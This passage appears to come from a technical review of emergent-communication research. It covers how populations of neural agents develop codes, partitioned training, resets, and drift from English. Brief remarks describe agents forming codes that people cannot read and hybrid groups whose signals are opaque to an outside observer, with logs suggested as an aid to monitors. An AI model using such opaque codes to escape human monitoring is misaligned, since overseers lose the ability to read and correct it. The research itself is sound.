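In *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication* (not the paper that split the loss into two terms), Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) asked why larger groups of people develop more regular languages when larger groups of networks don't. Earlier neural studies had found little or no benefit from populations. *Revisiting populations in multiagent communication* (2023) notes several such negative results and explains them by proving that a fully connected population optimises the same objective as one pair.

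Rita and colleagues first reproduced the negative result with objects that had four attributes of four values each. Speakers in larger groups didn't agree with each other more closely, their messages weren't more regular, and listeners were no better at reconstructing new objects. All four measures correlated negatively with group size.

They suspected that the agents were too much alike. To vary how fast an agent learned, they gave it a probability $p$ of updating its weights after each game. They then varied the ratio

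$$\rho = \frac{p_{\text{speaker}}}{p_{\text{listener}}}$$

in groups of two speakers and two listeners. When the speakers learned much faster than the listeners, the two speakers used nearly the same messages, each kept to almost one message per object, the codes became more regular, and accuracy on new objects came close to perfect. When the listeners learned much faster, all of this went into reverse. The ratio mattered far more than the absolute speeds.

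This fits the prediction from the loss split that a slow listener constrains the speaker more than a quick one does. However, these listeners had not learned English, so they could not keep the speaker close to it.

Rita and colleagues next gave each agent in a larger group its own $p$, drawn at random from a log-normal distribution. This time, as the groups grew from two speakers and two listeners to twenty of each, the speakers' agreement went from low to almost perfect, and the measure of regularity rose by 22% on average. Results varied much less between runs, but accuracy on new objects didn't change.

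One likely reason is that a larger group has a better chance of including a very slow listener. With the distribution the researchers used, about one listener in ten updates after fewer than 10% of its games. The chance of including at least one listener this slow is 18% in a group with two listeners and 87% in a group with twenty. Rita and colleagues suggest that these listeners act as a bottleneck that forces speakers to structure their messages.

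Even so, the large mixed groups never did better than the best group of two speakers and two listeners with a well-chosen speed ratio. Slowing down the listeners seems to be an easier way to get a more regular code than adding agents.

### When the group first learns a language

In *NeLLCom-X*, Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza (2024) taught their agents an artificial language before letting them talk in groups. Its sentences describe who did what to whom, with ten characters and eight actions. The verb always comes last. The subject comes first in half of the sentences, and the object comes first in the other half. Half of the sentences also have a marker after the object. Without the marker, "Tom Jerry chase" could mean that either one chased the other.

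The agents took turns as speaker and listener in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 20. Each agent played about 200 sessions with others, whatever the size of its group. At first they recovered the whole meaning of about 25% of the sentences they hadn't trained on, and by the end they recovered between 60% and 80% for all group sizes.

They did this by changing the language. A listener needs either a reliable word order or a marker, so a language with both is redundant. In pairs, variation in word order correlated only weakly with use of the marker (0.32), because many pairs had kept both a reliable order and the marker. In groups of 20 the correlation was 0.73, so the groups with a fixed order had mostly dropped the marker. In pairs trained for twice as long, the correlation was still only 0.33.

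The two correlations are weaker evidence for an effect of size than they appear. There were only ten groups of 20, and a correlation of 0.73 from ten points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Each point is also an average over the group's members, and averaging over more agents reduces individual noise, which can raise a correlation by itself.

In the study, word order became more fixed in groups of 8 and 20 than in smaller ones, so the larger groups moved further from the even mixture of word orders they were taught. This was an improvement for the agents, because the original language was ambiguous. But it was still language drift, and being in a group of 20 didn't prevent it.

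Another experiment by Lian and colleagues bears on the claim that private codes are a burden to agents. The researchers paired an agent that mostly put the subject first with one that mostly put the object first. Normally, each agent also practised now and then by sending messages to its own listening network. Without this practice, the two agents still came to understand each other, but largely lost the ability to understand their own messages. In many pairs, each agent spoke with one word order and understood the other order. The pair in effect had a separate code for each direction, and keeping both added little burden because speaking and listening mostly used separate weights.

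### A population that grows during training

When the networks in a static population all learn from each other, they may all adapt to the same habits, much as a single pair would. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, attribute earlier populations' failure to produce agents that could talk to people to this loss of diversity. To address it, they keep copies of past agents and train against the whole collection.

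They start with a speaker and a listener that have learned from 5,000 human captions. A second listener, the meta-listener, then trains to work with all the stored speakers. It uses a technique called MAML, which looks for weights that a single learning step can adapt to any one of several partners. If $\mathcal{L}_S$ is the loss with speaker $S$, $B$ is the collection of stored speakers and $\alpha$ is the size of the learning step, the meta-listener's weights $\phi$ minimise

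$$\sum_{S \in B} \mathcal{L}_S\big(\phi - \alpha \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_S(\phi)\big)$$

The newest speaker then plays with the meta-listener, trains on the human captions again, and joins the collection. A meta-speaker trains in the same way with stored listeners, and the cycle repeats. At the end, both meta-agents train once more on the human captions.

The researchers tested this in two games. The speaker described a photograph in English in one, and an English sentence in German in the other. The table uses BLEU to compare the messages with human ones. "Supervised self-play", a method by Lowe and colleagues (2020), alternates reward training with practice on human language. Here it is used with only one speaker and one listener.

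| Method | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Human captions or translations only | 24.2 | 20.8 |
| Supervised self-play, one pair | 26.1 | 21.7 |
| Seeded iterated learning, one pair | 25.6 | 21.6 |
| Static population with a meta-learner | 25.4 | 21.1 |
| Population with some agents periodically reset | 28.4 | 23.9 |
| Growing population with meta-learners | 29.3 | 25.2 |

Reward training improved the language in every row, so none of these methods showed net drift on this measure. All of them also used the human data. The static population did slightly worse than a single pair trained with supervised self-play, which agrees with the results for codes learned from scratch. The large gains came from the two methods that kept changing which agents were in the population.

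In the German game, a simpler change had almost as large an effect as the growing population. When the researchers let the pretrained speaker sample each word from the 40 most likely ones instead of always choosing the most likely one, its score rose from 20.8 to 24.6, which is 0.6 points below the growing population's score.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the photograph game with people, in 1,000 games with a human listener and 400 with a human speaker. No participant played two games in a row with the same agent, so nobody could get used to an agent's habits. In both roles, the growing population's agents outperformed agents from the other methods, but they did not do as well as two people playing together. This is stronger evidence of legibility than the ratings of the picture dialogues, because people had to act on the messages.

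To test agents with unfamiliar partners, the researchers ran the whole procedure five times and paired speakers and listeners from different runs. Accuracy barely fell. With the static population, however, agents did well with partners from their own run but much less reliably with partners from other runs, so learning from human captions wasn't enough by itself to make agents from different runs compatible.

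It's harder to say why the method works. Gupta and colleagues attribute its success to diversity, noting that the meta-listener's accuracy varied more from speaker to speaker as the collection grew. But that could also happen if some of the stored speakers were worse. Accuracy fell when the researchers had agents play with random members of the collection instead of the meta-agents, and it fell further when they retrained the meta-agents from scratch each time. The method's success therefore depends on more than the size of the collection.

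### Many tasks in place of many partners

Jacob and colleagues studied a listener that serves several speakers with different needs. In their two-button game, a poor speaker can lead a competent listener to adopt the reversed code. The first speaker needs the red button for a triangle and the blue one for a square. The researchers added a second speaker that needs blue for a triangle and red for a square.

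Write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two speakers' rates of ordinary usage and $l$ for the listener's. With very small training steps, the three change at the rates

$$\dot s_1 = \dot s_2 \propto 2l - 1, \qquad \dot l \propto s_1 + s_2 - 1$$

The theorem assumes that both speakers start with the same weights. A speaker that says "push red" for 20% of triangles is then right 20% of the time in one task and 80% in the other, because the tasks are opposites. So $s_1 + s_2 = 1$ at the start, and the two speakers' effects on the listener cancel. If $l$ starts above $\tfrac12$, both speakers move towards ordinary usage, which makes $s_1 + s_2$ greater than 1 and moves the listener the same way. The listener therefore never drifts, however badly the speakers start.

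The second speaker provides this protection only because its task is the opposite of the first's. If both speakers had the same task and were right 20% of the time, $s_1 + s_2$ would be 0.4. A listener that starts at 70% would get worse faster than the speakers improved, and the group would end up with the reversed code. The proof also assumes the model's one-parameter agents, and real tasks are rarely exact opposites.

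To see whether the idea carries over, Jacob and colleagues used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build armies of units such as archers and dragons. A speaker network gives an order, such as to attack with a dragon, and a listener network turns it into moves for every unit. Both first learned from about 76,000 orders and responses by human players. The speaker could only choose among the 500 most common human orders, so its grammar couldn't deteriorate, but the listener could still start to treat an order as meaning something else.

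The researchers then trained the agents to win. In the single-task condition, one speaker and one listener played by the original rules. In the multitask condition, one listener served three speakers, each playing a version of the game in which the units had different strengths. Afterwards the researchers paired the listeners with unfamiliar speakers. One speaker had only imitated people, and the others had trained on new versions of the game. The table shows the share of games won. "Longer" means three times as many training games.

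| Unfamiliar speaker | Single task | Single task, longer | Three tasks | Three tasks, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people | 48.4% | 59.2% | 60.7% | 67.2% |
| Trained on version D | 74.8% | 85.9% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| Trained on version E | 57.5% | 68.7% | 72.9% | 76.6% |
| Trained on version F | 73.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

The multitask listener scores 12 to 15 points higher than the single-task listener in the first column, but it also had three times as much experience, because it played the standard number of games in each of three versions. The longer single-task training is a fairer comparison, and against it the multitask listener's advantage is only 1.5 to 4.2 points. With 2,000 test games per figure, the smallest of these differences is about one standard error and the others are two or three.

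More training on a single task also improved results with unfamiliar speakers. With the speaker that imitates people, the single-task listener rose from 48.4% to 59.2%. It improved more with its own partner, from 65.7% to 86.9%, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar speakers widened from 17 to 28 points. Some of the gap must come from strategy, since a speaker trained to win gives better orders than one that only imitates people.

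Jacob and colleagues also ran a more direct test, checking which unit the listener builds when the order names one. They added up the probabilities of building the wrong unit over all the unit types. The total was 2.98 for the single-task listener and 1.98 for the multitask one. Some words changed more than others. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen under the original rules, so a listener that builds spearmen when ordered to build swordsmen wins a few more games. Different rules change which units are worth building, so a misreading that helps under one set of rules may lose games under another. Jacob and colleagues don't give the total for the listener before reward training, so some of the remaining 1.98 may be mistakes it was already making.

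## Controlling which agents learn from each other

Larger groups of networks have mostly not developed better codes than single pairs. *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* (Michel, Rita and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the listeners. In the usual design, as Rita and colleagues describe it, every speaker meets every listener equally often and both learn from every round, so each listener learns from all the speakers at once.

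Suppose a listener meets $N$ speakers equally often. Its average loss is the same as its loss with one imaginary speaker that picks one of the $N$ at random in each round and sends that speaker's message. The imaginary speaker sends $m$ for object $x$ with probability

$$\bar\pi(m \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(m \mid x)$$

The best listener for one speaker is that speaker's Bayesian posterior, so the best listener for the group is the posterior of this mixture:

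$$\bar\rho^*(x \mid m) = \frac{p(x)\,\bar\pi(m \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\bar\pi(m \mid x')}$$

If every speaker meets every listener, all the listeners have this same optimum. The speakers' average reward is then

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \bar\pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R\big(x, \bar\rho^*(\cdot \mid m)\big)\right]$$

Individual speakers affect $J$ only through their mixture, $\bar\pi$. A single speaker with its best listener has the same objective, with $\pi$ in place of $\bar\pi$, and it can produce any mixture by varying its wording. A group of fifty therefore optimises the same objective as one pair.

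This result applies at the optimum. It assumes that the listeners have enough capacity to learn the mixture and that they do learn it during training. Groups of different sizes can still behave differently before they reach the optimum.

### Two codes with nothing to unite them

Suppose speaker 1 sends w1 for object A and w2 for object B, while speaker 2 sends w3 for A and w4 for B. Two listeners each hear both speakers. They learn that w1 and w3 mean A and that w2 and w4 mean B. Every round then succeeds, so neither speaker gains anything by adopting the other's words.

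The codes would clash if speaker 2 used w1 for B, because a listener that heard w1 could only guess its meaning. The reward therefore discourages clashes between codes but not other differences. The argument that a group will come to share one code assumes that each listener understands only one, but a listener with enough capacity can learn several.

Networks usually have more than enough possible messages for separate codes. In Michel and colleagues' experiments, a message had up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which allows about $10^{13}$ messages. Twenty speakers with entirely separate codes for 10,000 objects would need only 200,000 messages.

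Kim and Oh (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Varying Group Sizes and Connectivities*, found that larger groups use more varied messages. Half of their agents could see only colours and the other half only shapes, so they had to exchange messages to find a target, such as a blue circle, among ten objects. As the number of agents grew into the hundreds, different agents' messages for the same observation became less alike, but the success rate held steady. The same happened in an ordinary referential game with photographs.

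### Giving each listener one teacher

Michel and colleagues' remedy is partitioned training. They match each speaker with one listener and treat the two as a single agent, much as a person both speaks and understands. Each training round then works as follows:

1. Pick speaker $i$ and any listener $j$ that it is allowed to meet.
2. Speaker $i$ describes an object, listener $j$ tries to identify it, and speaker $i$ learns from the resulting reward.
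3. Listener $i$ reads the same message and learns from the correct answer. Listener $j$ learns nothing unless $j = i$.

So a speaker earns rewards from several listeners, one at a time, while each listener learns from one speaker. *One-to-Many Communication and Compositionality in Emergent Communication* points out that most population studies also send each message to a single listener. The extra reading in step 3 added about 5% to the training time. It also lets listeners update as often as speakers. Slow listeners are known to make codes more regular, so this rules them out as the cause of any benefit.

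Listener $i$'s optimum is now $\rho_i^*$, the posterior of speaker $i$ alone. Write $J_{ij}$ for speaker $i$'s expected reward with listener $j$ when that listener is at its optimum. If speaker $i$ meets $K$ listeners equally often, including its own, it maximises

$$J_i = \frac{1}{K}\Big(\underbrace{J_{ii}}_{\text{internal success}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}}_{\text{mutual intelligibility}}\Big)$$

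An isolated pair would maximise only the first term. The second is high only if listeners that have learned other speakers' usage also correctly interpret speaker $i$'s messages.

In the two-code example, listener 1 now learns only w1 and w2, and listener 2 learns only w3 and w4. Suppose a listener guesses when it receives a word its own speaker never uses. The table shows how often speaker 2 succeeds when describing object A, averaged over both listeners.

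| Speaker 2's word for A | Standard training | Partitioned, at first | Partitioned, once listener 2 knows w1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w3 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| w1 | 100% | 75% | 100% |

At first, speaker 2 gains nothing by switching to w1, because listener 1 would understand it but listener 2 would have to guess. But a speaker that explores will sometimes send w1 anyway. Sending w1 to listener 1 earns a reward when the target is A and never when it is B, so speaker 2 comes to use the word mainly for A. Listener 2 learns this meaning from speaker 2, and w1 then succeeds with both listeners. Speaker 1 may pick up w3 in the same way, leaving the group with two synonyms for A. In either case, each listener ends up understanding both speakers.

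### Unfamiliar partners on a ring

An unfamiliar-partner test pairs a speaker with a listener that has never trained with it, and neither learns during the test. The test objects should also be new, so that pairs that trained together can't do better just by remembering the objects.

Michel and colleagues arranged 20 speaker–listener agents in a ring. Each speaker trained with its own listener and those of its two neighbours. Most pairs therefore never trained together, but a chain of training partners connects any two agents. The objects were either ImageNet photographs or combinations of four attributes with ten values each. The table gives averages over three runs, with the standard deviation across pairs after the ± sign. Similarity is one minus the normalised edit distance between two speakers' messages, so identical messages score 1.

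| Data and training | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Similarity, familiar | Similarity, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 97.1% ± 1.1 | 5.4% ± 13.6 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet, partitioned | 99.8% ± 0.1 | 96.2% ± 3.3 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Attributes, standard | 99.9% ± 0.2 | 7.8% ± 18.3 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Attributes, partitioned | 99.8% ± 0.2 | 40.4% ± 29.4 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

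The two methods produced almost the same scores with familiar partners. On ImageNet, agents given standard training understood their neighbours, but accuracy was close to zero between agents two or more places apart on the ring, where the listener had never trained on the speaker's messages. Under partitioned training, accuracy fell gradually with distance, to about 95% on the opposite side of the ring.

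The attribute results are much weaker. Unfamiliar pairs averaged 40% with a standard deviation of 29 points, so some understood each other fairly well and others hardly at all.

The similarity scores also make it doubtful that the agents shared a language in the sense of sending the same messages. Unfamiliar ImageNet pairs succeeded 96% of the time even though their speakers' messages had an average similarity of only 0.37. The standard deviations of similarity among unfamiliar pairs were 0.15 to 0.19, roughly as large as the gaps between the two training methods or larger.

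During standard training on ImageNet, accuracy rose for all pairs in roughly the first ten passes through the data. After that, training partners kept their gains, but accuracy fell for all other pairs. Under partitioned training, accuracy between distant agents rose quickly once training partners had reached about 99%, and was still rising slowly after 150 passes. Michel and colleagues kept the version of each population that did best on validation data across a sample of all pairs, including unfamiliar ones. Under both methods, this favoured versions that communicated well with unfamiliar partners, yet the standard populations still failed the test.

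The ring is an extreme case because each agent has only two neighbours. When the researchers added more neighbours, standard training did much better on the attribute data:

| Neighbours per agent | Standard, unfamiliar partners | Partitioned, unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8% | 40.4% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 98.1% | 99.9% |

With six neighbours, partitioning hardly matters for this test. The equilibrium analysis doesn't predict the improvement under standard training, since a listener with six neighbours could still learn seven separate codes. That is presumably harder than learning one, so speakers whose messages resemble the others' may earn more reward while the listeners are still learning. Adding partners can therefore help, even though it doesn't change the objective at the optimum.

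All these unfamiliar partners came from the same population. Populations that train separately have no contact through which to settle on the same code, and partitioning doesn't change that. Pairing agents from separate runs, as Gupta and colleagues did, is a harder test.

### Partitioning and the effect of group size

Michel and colleagues also asked whether partitioned groups develop more regular codes. They measured regularity with topographic similarity, the rank correlation between how different two objects are and how different their messages are. It is high when a small change to an object, such as changing one attribute, leads to a small change in its message.

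In fully connected groups under standard training, group size had almost no effect. Groups of 3 and groups of 20 both scored about 30 on a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation. Under partitioned training, groups of 20 scored about 10 points higher than groups of 5.

Even a little learning from other speakers reduced the benefit. In groups of ten, regularity dropped when listeners trained on other speakers' messages with a probability of only 0.1, and it kept falling as the probability rose to 1. Accuracy stayed above 99% in every group, so it didn't reflect the loss of regularity.

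The researchers then kept the partition and reduced the weight on mutual intelligibility. A weight of 0.5 gives ordinary partitioned training, and a weight of zero leaves ten isolated pairs.

| Weight on mutual intelligibility | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.1 |
| 0.1 | 37.2 |
| 0.01 | 33.3 |
| 0.001 | 22.7 |
| 0 | 25.6 |

A weight of just 0.01 on the mutual term preserved most of the effect. Michel and colleagues argue that once a speaker and its own listener understand each other almost perfectly, the internal term gives the speaker little gradient, so most of what remains comes from the mutual term. Occasional contact with other agents' listeners may therefore be enough, as long as those listeners don't learn from the speaker in return.

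### Who is connected to whom

Changing which agents meet can also change how far a code spreads, even if both partners learn in every round. In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) studied this with agents that both send and receive messages. Each agent in a pair saw part of an image, and the two exchanged 8-bit messages before each chose one of ten captions. They succeeded only if both chose correctly.

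The researchers first trained two communities of ten separately, then connected some of their members. Agents without a direct link to the other community also learned to communicate with it. With cross-community games twice as frequent as games within a community, success between the communities after 200,000 plays depended on the share of possible links that existed:

| Share of cross-community links | Success between communities |
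|---|---|
| 10% | 42.1% |
| 15% | 51.1% |
| 20% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 66.7% |
| 75% | 66.3% |

Adding links beyond 20% barely improved success. The frequency of contact also mattered. With 20% of the links but cross-community games only half as frequent as games within a community, success was 52.4%.

When one community was clearly larger, its code replaced the smaller community's. Communities of nearly equal size developed a mixture of their codes, with less varied messages than either original.

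In a chain of five communities, agents from adjacent communities understood each other almost as well as agents from the same community did, but agents from opposite ends of the chain performed near chance. Doubling the size of the middle community brought the central three closer together but made communication between the ends worse. These differences disappeared when the researchers connected every community to every other. Agents may therefore pass a test with unfamiliar partners from nearby communities and fail it with partners from distant ones, and an average over all pairs can hide those failures.

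Kim and Oh looked for the best way to use a limited number of links. With 16 agents on each side, they let each agent message only three on the other side, or 19% of the possible links. They then measured success across all pairs.

| Pattern of links | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No communication | 23.6% |
| Everyone sends to the same three agents | 38.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 45.4% |
| Random | 57.8% |
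| Found by search | 89.4% |
| All possible links | 95.0% |

In the best pattern, one agent on each side became a hub that received messages from more than 12 of the 16 agents opposite. Hubs alone weren't enough, because when everyone sent messages to the same three agents, the other 13 on each side had no practice as listeners. The search selected patterns for high success across all pairs, so its score doesn't show what a group would do if left to form its own links.

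### Success without a shared interpretation

Like Lian and colleagues, Graesser and colleagues found pairs of agents with a separate code for each direction. The two agents did well together, but each one's success rate fell to chance, 10%, when it played with a copy of itself. In groups of three or more, agents did as well with copies of themselves as with each other.

In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) isolate the problem in a smaller game. One agent, the speaker, sees a red or green light and sends a signal. The other, the listener, can't see the light and has to open or close a switch. The speaker can't see what the listener does. Both receive the same reward, 1 for the correct action and −1 for the wrong one, but neither knows which action each colour requires.

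Suppose red requires opening the switch and green requires closing it. Agent 1 sends w1 for red, and agent 2 opens the switch. When they swap roles, agent 2 sends w1 for green, and agent 1 closes the switch. Every round can succeed this way, although the agents respond to w1 with opposite actions. Kondylidis and colleagues count the speaker's intent as met only if the speaker would itself have taken the listener's action on hearing that signal. This measures whether the two agents interpret the signal alike. "Intent" is perhaps too strong a word, since the speaker's goal is the reward, which it gets even when they interpret the signal differently.

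The researchers ran each condition 1,000 times with simple agents that keep a running score for each use of a signal. After 10,000 rounds, they changed which agents could interact and ran another 10,000. The table shows the average reward and the share of rounds in which the intent was met, at the end of each phase.

| First phase | Reward | Intent met | Change | Final reward | Final intent met |
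|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 0.49 | A third joins | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Three agents, all pairs interact | 0.99 | 0.98 | A fourth joins | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Three agents, one pair kept apart | 0.99 | 0.50 | That pair may interact | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Both groups of three earned the same reward in the first phase, but the agents in the restricted group interpreted signals the same way only half the time. Their reward fell once the two separated agents could meet, and more training hardly improved it. This may be partly because the agents had stopped deliberately exploring after 5,000 rounds, when they had already built up large scores for their old habits. Agents that keep exploring might recover.

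A group of four agents with the same kind of restriction did no better. The researchers split the group into two sides of two, and each agent could interact only with those on the other side. Agents on the same side never interacted, but their signals were much more similar than those of the population as a whole, presumably because they had adapted to the same partners.

Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared interpretations require at least three agents that all interact with each other. A slightly weaker condition seems to be enough. Without spare signals, agents can hold opposite interpretations only if they can be split into two groups, with each agent interacting only with agents in the other group. This split is possible with two agents, or with three if one pair never interacts. If all three interact, it is impossible because two of them must be in the same group. It is also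 impossible in a ring of five, where each agent interacts with only two others, and in any other closed loop with an odd number of agents.

Agents that choose their own partners can create such a division themselves. In the simulations in *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2022), agents learned both which signals to use and whom to visit. Some agents formed a "hybrid" group in 87% of 1,000 runs with two states and two signals. In a hybrid group, two types of agents with opposite codes seek each other out and avoid their own type. With three states and three signals, 71% of agents ended up in hybrid groups.

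An outside observer who sees only a hybrid group's signals learns nothing about the state of the world, because the same signal means opposite things depending on which type of agent sends it. But each agent uses its signals consistently, so an observer who also knew the speaker and the true state could work out the code. Logs that identify the speaker of each message may therefore help people who monitor a group of agents.

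### Agreement with people

None of the agents in these experiments on links and partitions started with a human language, so agreement among them doesn't make their codes readable to people. Michel and colleagues suggest that regular codes may be easier for people to understand, but people would still have to learn them from examples.

Partitioning doesn't protect English in a pretrained group either, at least in the simple model with Jenny's yellow and green balls. Let each speaker $i$ use "Jenny has a ball" for yellow and "Jenny is outside" for green with probability $s_i$, and let each listener $i$ interpret the captions that way with probability $l_i$. Write $\bar s$ and $\bar l$ for the group averages. In a fully connected group, the success rate has these slopes:

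| Training | Slope for speaker $i$ | Slope for listener $i$ | Average listener slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $2\bar l - 1$ | $2\bar s - 1$ | $2\bar s - 1$ |
| Partitioned | $2\bar l - 1$ | $2s_i - 1$ | $2\bar s - 1$ |

The averages therefore change the same way under both methods as they do for a single pair. A small average deviation from one half still grows into a convention that no human reader knows.

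A larger group may start with a smaller average lean because individual leans partly cancel. If 20 speakers each lean by 0.05 in a random direction, their average lean is typically about $0.05/\sqrt{20} = 0.011$. The smaller lean delays the drift but doesn't stop it. If all 20 are copies of one pretrained model, they have the same lean, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

One could add a frozen listener, trained on human captions, to the listeners that reward the speakers. The mutual-intelligibility term would then favour English wherever English is enough to tell the objects apart, although speakers could also learn to exploit the frozen listener's quirks. This would not prevent the convention about Jenny's ball. A listener that reads both captions as a person does would reward them equally, so it would only weaken the other listeners' push towards the convention.

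## Resetting and replacing partners during training

A private convention works only while both partners share it. If researchers wipe the listener's weights partway through training, the listener loses the pair's shared usages and has to learn them again from the speaker's messages. Until it has caught up, the speaker earns the most reward for messages that a beginner picks up quickly. Researchers who repeat the reset many times hope that the speaker will drop its odder usages, since every new listener would have to learn them one by one.

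The effect of resetting a listener depends on the state it is reset to. Resetting it to random weights favours whatever is easy for a blank network to learn. In the example of Jenny's yellow and green balls, such a listener learns only from the speaker, so it will learn that "Jenny has a ball" means the yellow one as readily as it learns anything else. If researchers instead reset the listener to its state after pretraining on English, it will at first interpret that caption as a person does, and guess which ball is meant. Until further training changes that interpretation, the speaker gets more reward for "Jenny has a yellow ball", so this kind of reset favours English.

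### One listener after another

In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) tested resetting the listener to random weights. The speaker describes one of 32 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of four shapes, using two symbols from a vocabulary of eight, and the listener picks that object out of five. In the reset condition, the speaker trained with 50 listeners in turn, for 6,000 iterations each. In the comparison condition, it trained with a single listener for all 300,000.

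The researchers first checked that regular codes are easier to teach. They built a code in which one symbol always gives the colour and the other always gives the shape, then made 100 scrambled versions by randomly reassigning the same messages to the objects. New listeners learned the regular code much faster than the scrambled ones.

The trained agents succeeded about 97% of the time with or without resets, so the success rate did not distinguish their codes. To compare the codes, Li and Bowling froze each speaker and taught its language to 30 new listeners. The languages from the reset condition were easier to teach and had become easier over the course of training, while those from the other condition had become harder. Topographic similarity rose to 0.59 with resets and fell to 0.51 without them. These are averages over 1,000 runs, so the difference is real, but it is modest on a scale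 where a perfectly regular language scores 1.

One of the better languages from the reset condition scored 0.97. Every colour had its own first symbol, and every shape had its own second symbol, except the circle, which had two.

### Why the effect fades in a larger group

Li and Bowling expected a group of listeners with different amounts of experience to strengthen the effect. They tried groups of one, two and ten listeners. Every listener in a group received every message, and the speaker earned the group's average reward. Li and Bowling still reset each listener after 6,000 iterations, but staggered the resets so that only one listener was new at a time.

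During training, an experienced listener succeeds about 90% of the time, and a new one guesses correctly 20% of the time because there are five objects. In a group of $N$ listeners, the average success rate just after a reset should therefore be

$$\frac{0.9\,(N-1) + 0.2}{N}$$

This gives 20% for one listener, 55% for two and 83% for ten, close to the observed rates of 20%, about 55% and about 82%. The benefit shrank as the dips became shallower. Topographic similarity ended at 0.59, 0.57 and 0.56, and the larger groups' languages were harder to teach.

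Every listener trains for the same 6,000 iterations, so over a whole run beginners supply the same share of the speaker's reward whatever the group's size. Group size changes only the timing. With ten listeners, nine always know most of the current code, so the speaker loses more reward than it gains if it switches to a message that would suit the newcomer better but is unfamiliar to the others.

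Li and Bowling explain the effect by the speaker's exploration. To the usual REINFORCE gradient they add the term

$$\lambda\,\nabla_\theta H\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the speaker's choices, which is high when it varies its messages, and $\lambda$ sets how much variety is worth. A brand-new listener guesses, so its choices don't depend on the message, and the REINFORCE term averages to zero. For a while only the entropy term acts, and it makes the speaker vary its messages until some of them start to work. In a group of ten, the nine other listeners keep rewarding the existing code throughout.

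The measurements fit this account. The speaker's entropy jumped after each reset with one or two listeners, but not with ten. When the researchers reset all ten listeners at once, topographic similarity rose to 0.59 again.

It is unclear whether newcomers help because they have to learn, or only because they disrupt the speaker's habits. Li and Bowling found that with $\lambda$ at 0.05 instead of 0.1, there was too little exploration for new listeners to have a visible effect. Raising $\lambda$ at intervals while keeping the same listener would help separate the two explanations. Lack of exploration may also be why a newcomer helped the trained pairs of Kondylidis and colleagues so little, since those agents had stopped deliberately exploring by the time it joined.

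### A fresh listener for every speaker update

After a reset, Li and Bowling's listener had 6,000 iterations in which to learn messages for only 32 objects. It could memorise them all and spend most of its life as an experienced partner. Rita and colleagues used much shorter lives in the experiments behind their split of the loss into an information term and a co-adaptation term. They compared three ways of training the listener:

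- A continuous listener learns alongside the speaker throughout, as in ordinary joint training.
- A partial listener restarts from random weights after every single update of the speaker, then trains for a fixed number of steps before the speaker updates again.
- An early-stopping listener also restarts after every speaker update, but trains until its performance on a separate validation set stops improving.

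The table shows how well a new listener could interpret each speaker's messages about unseen objects, how regular the code was, and the co-adaptation loss on new objects. It also includes the researchers' best result without resets, which came from applying weight decay to the listener and removing a normalisation layer.

| Listener | Generalisation | Topographic similarity | Co-adaptation loss |
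|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.58 | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| Continuous, regularised | 0.87 | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Early stopping | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Partial, best number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

The partial listener's results depended on how long it trained. With fewer than 50 steps, accuracy was low even on the training objects. Between 50 and 250 steps, accuracy was close to its best on both training and new objects. Beyond 250 steps, it was at its maximum on the training objects but collapsed on new ones. Continuous listeners did about as badly as the most overtrained partial ones.

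An invented example suggests why it helps to reset or replace the listener after brief training. Suppose the speaker uses "r" for red and "c" for circle in most of its messages, but calls the red circle "zq". A briefly trained listener has learned "r" and "c" from many objects and "zq" from only one. It might give the red circle a probability of 0.6 on reading "rc", a message it has never seen, and 0.3 on reading "zq". The speaker then gets more reward for the regular message and switches to it. A listener with ten times the training has memorised "zq" and gives the red circle a probability of 0.99 on reading it, so switching would not increase the speaker's reward. A listener with hardly any training gives every object about the same probability, whatever the message.

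Rita and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs. The listener had to find the target among 1,000 candidates, and the researchers sometimes cut the training set to a twentieth or a hundredth of its size. These are the accuracies on new pictures:

| Training pictures | Faces, continuous | Faces, early stopping | ImageNet, continuous | ImageNet, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94% | 97% | 96% | 98% |
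| One in 20 | 67% | 80% | 77% | 81% |
| One in 100 | 39% | 69% | 51% | 64% |

Resets helped most when the agents had few pictures and could most easily memorise them. Topographic similarity didn't rise with accuracy. With a hundredth of the faces, it was 0.32 for the continuous listener and 0.30 for the early-stopping one. Either the better codes for photographs weren't more regular, or this measure misses the kind of regularity they had.

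No person read any of these messages, so their legibility to humans remains untested.

### Easy for a network and easy for a person

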